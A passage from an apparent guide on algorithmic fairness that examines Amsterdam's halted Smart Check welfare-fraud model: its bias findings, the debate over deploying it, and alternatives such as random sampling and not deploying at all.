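Some advisers doubted that better statistics could fix the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, concluded in March 2022 that the city should stop. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and the council considered it disproportionate to process everyone's data to find them. The city removed variables the council had criticised, such as year of birth, and continued. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting the average for migrants could still leave migrant women worse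 off. He also questioned whether a city should judge people by predictions at all.

The city ran the pilot on nearly 1,600 applications in the spring and summer of 2023. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The journalists also found that the model flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at picking the right ones.

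In its own, more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, the city says the model appeared to be better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and calls the bias analysis inconclusive. The journalists support their account with more detail, having published the measures and obtained totals for the pilot. But both comparisons with caseworkers are weak. Lighthouse Reports notes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the two were not compared simultaneously. The Pulitzer Center story instead describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model.

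Part of the failure arose because more than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A higher cut-off score would have reduced the number of people flagged, but it might not have removed the new bias.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination, a condition he had set. Some of the team wanted another year to improve the model. The city council agreed with his decision the following April.

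Measured against the procedure above, Amsterdam did several things well. It tested its caseworkers for bias too, chose a fairness measure for stated reasons, and let a named politician make the decision in public. Its weakest point was that city council members learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, after years of work. They therefore discussed a nearly finished system when they should have discussed whether to build one. Certainty was also an impossible condition, which the caseworkers could not have met either.

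### The option of not deploying

Stopping Smart Check returned the work to caseworkers. The city had found in its own analysis that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the journalists that going back to the old process was itself a decision. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated but still opposed the new one.

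Not deploying a system should therefore be one of the options in step 3, with its own figures for fairness, time and errors. It is the right choice if no version meets the legal minimums. It can also be right if the likely gain is small and mistakes would affect people who cannot easily cope with them. For example, a delayed payment can push a welfare applicant into debt before anyone corrects the error.

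The difficult case is a system that is flawed but might be no worse than the people it would assist. Green would require the agency to prove that using the algorithm is justified before adopting it. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why AI should have to meet a higher standard than people. Asking for proof first is reasonable because a new system can repeat one error across a whole city and is expensive to remove later. But whoever rejects the system should set a date for fixing the existing process. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but, as of mid-2025, had postponed it several times.

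There are also alternatives to both the model and the old routine. In *Risk profiling for social welfare re-examination*, a Dutch commission whose members included ombudsman staff, academics and an alderman favoured combining several ways of selecting people, including random samples. A random sample gives every applicant the same chance of being investigated and shows how common errors are, but most of those investigated will have done nothing wrong. As one council member suggested, Amsterdam could have spent the project's roughly 535,000 euros on more staff to talk to applicants. De Zwart proposed an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied for it.

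If the bank does not deploy the system, officers decide without the score. If they would approve 620 people in group A and 440 in group B, the ratio would be 0.71, and lending would be less equal than with the system in place and the overrides unchanged. If they would approve 600 and 510, the ratio would be 0.85, and the bank would need another reason, such as accuracy or speed, to keep the system.
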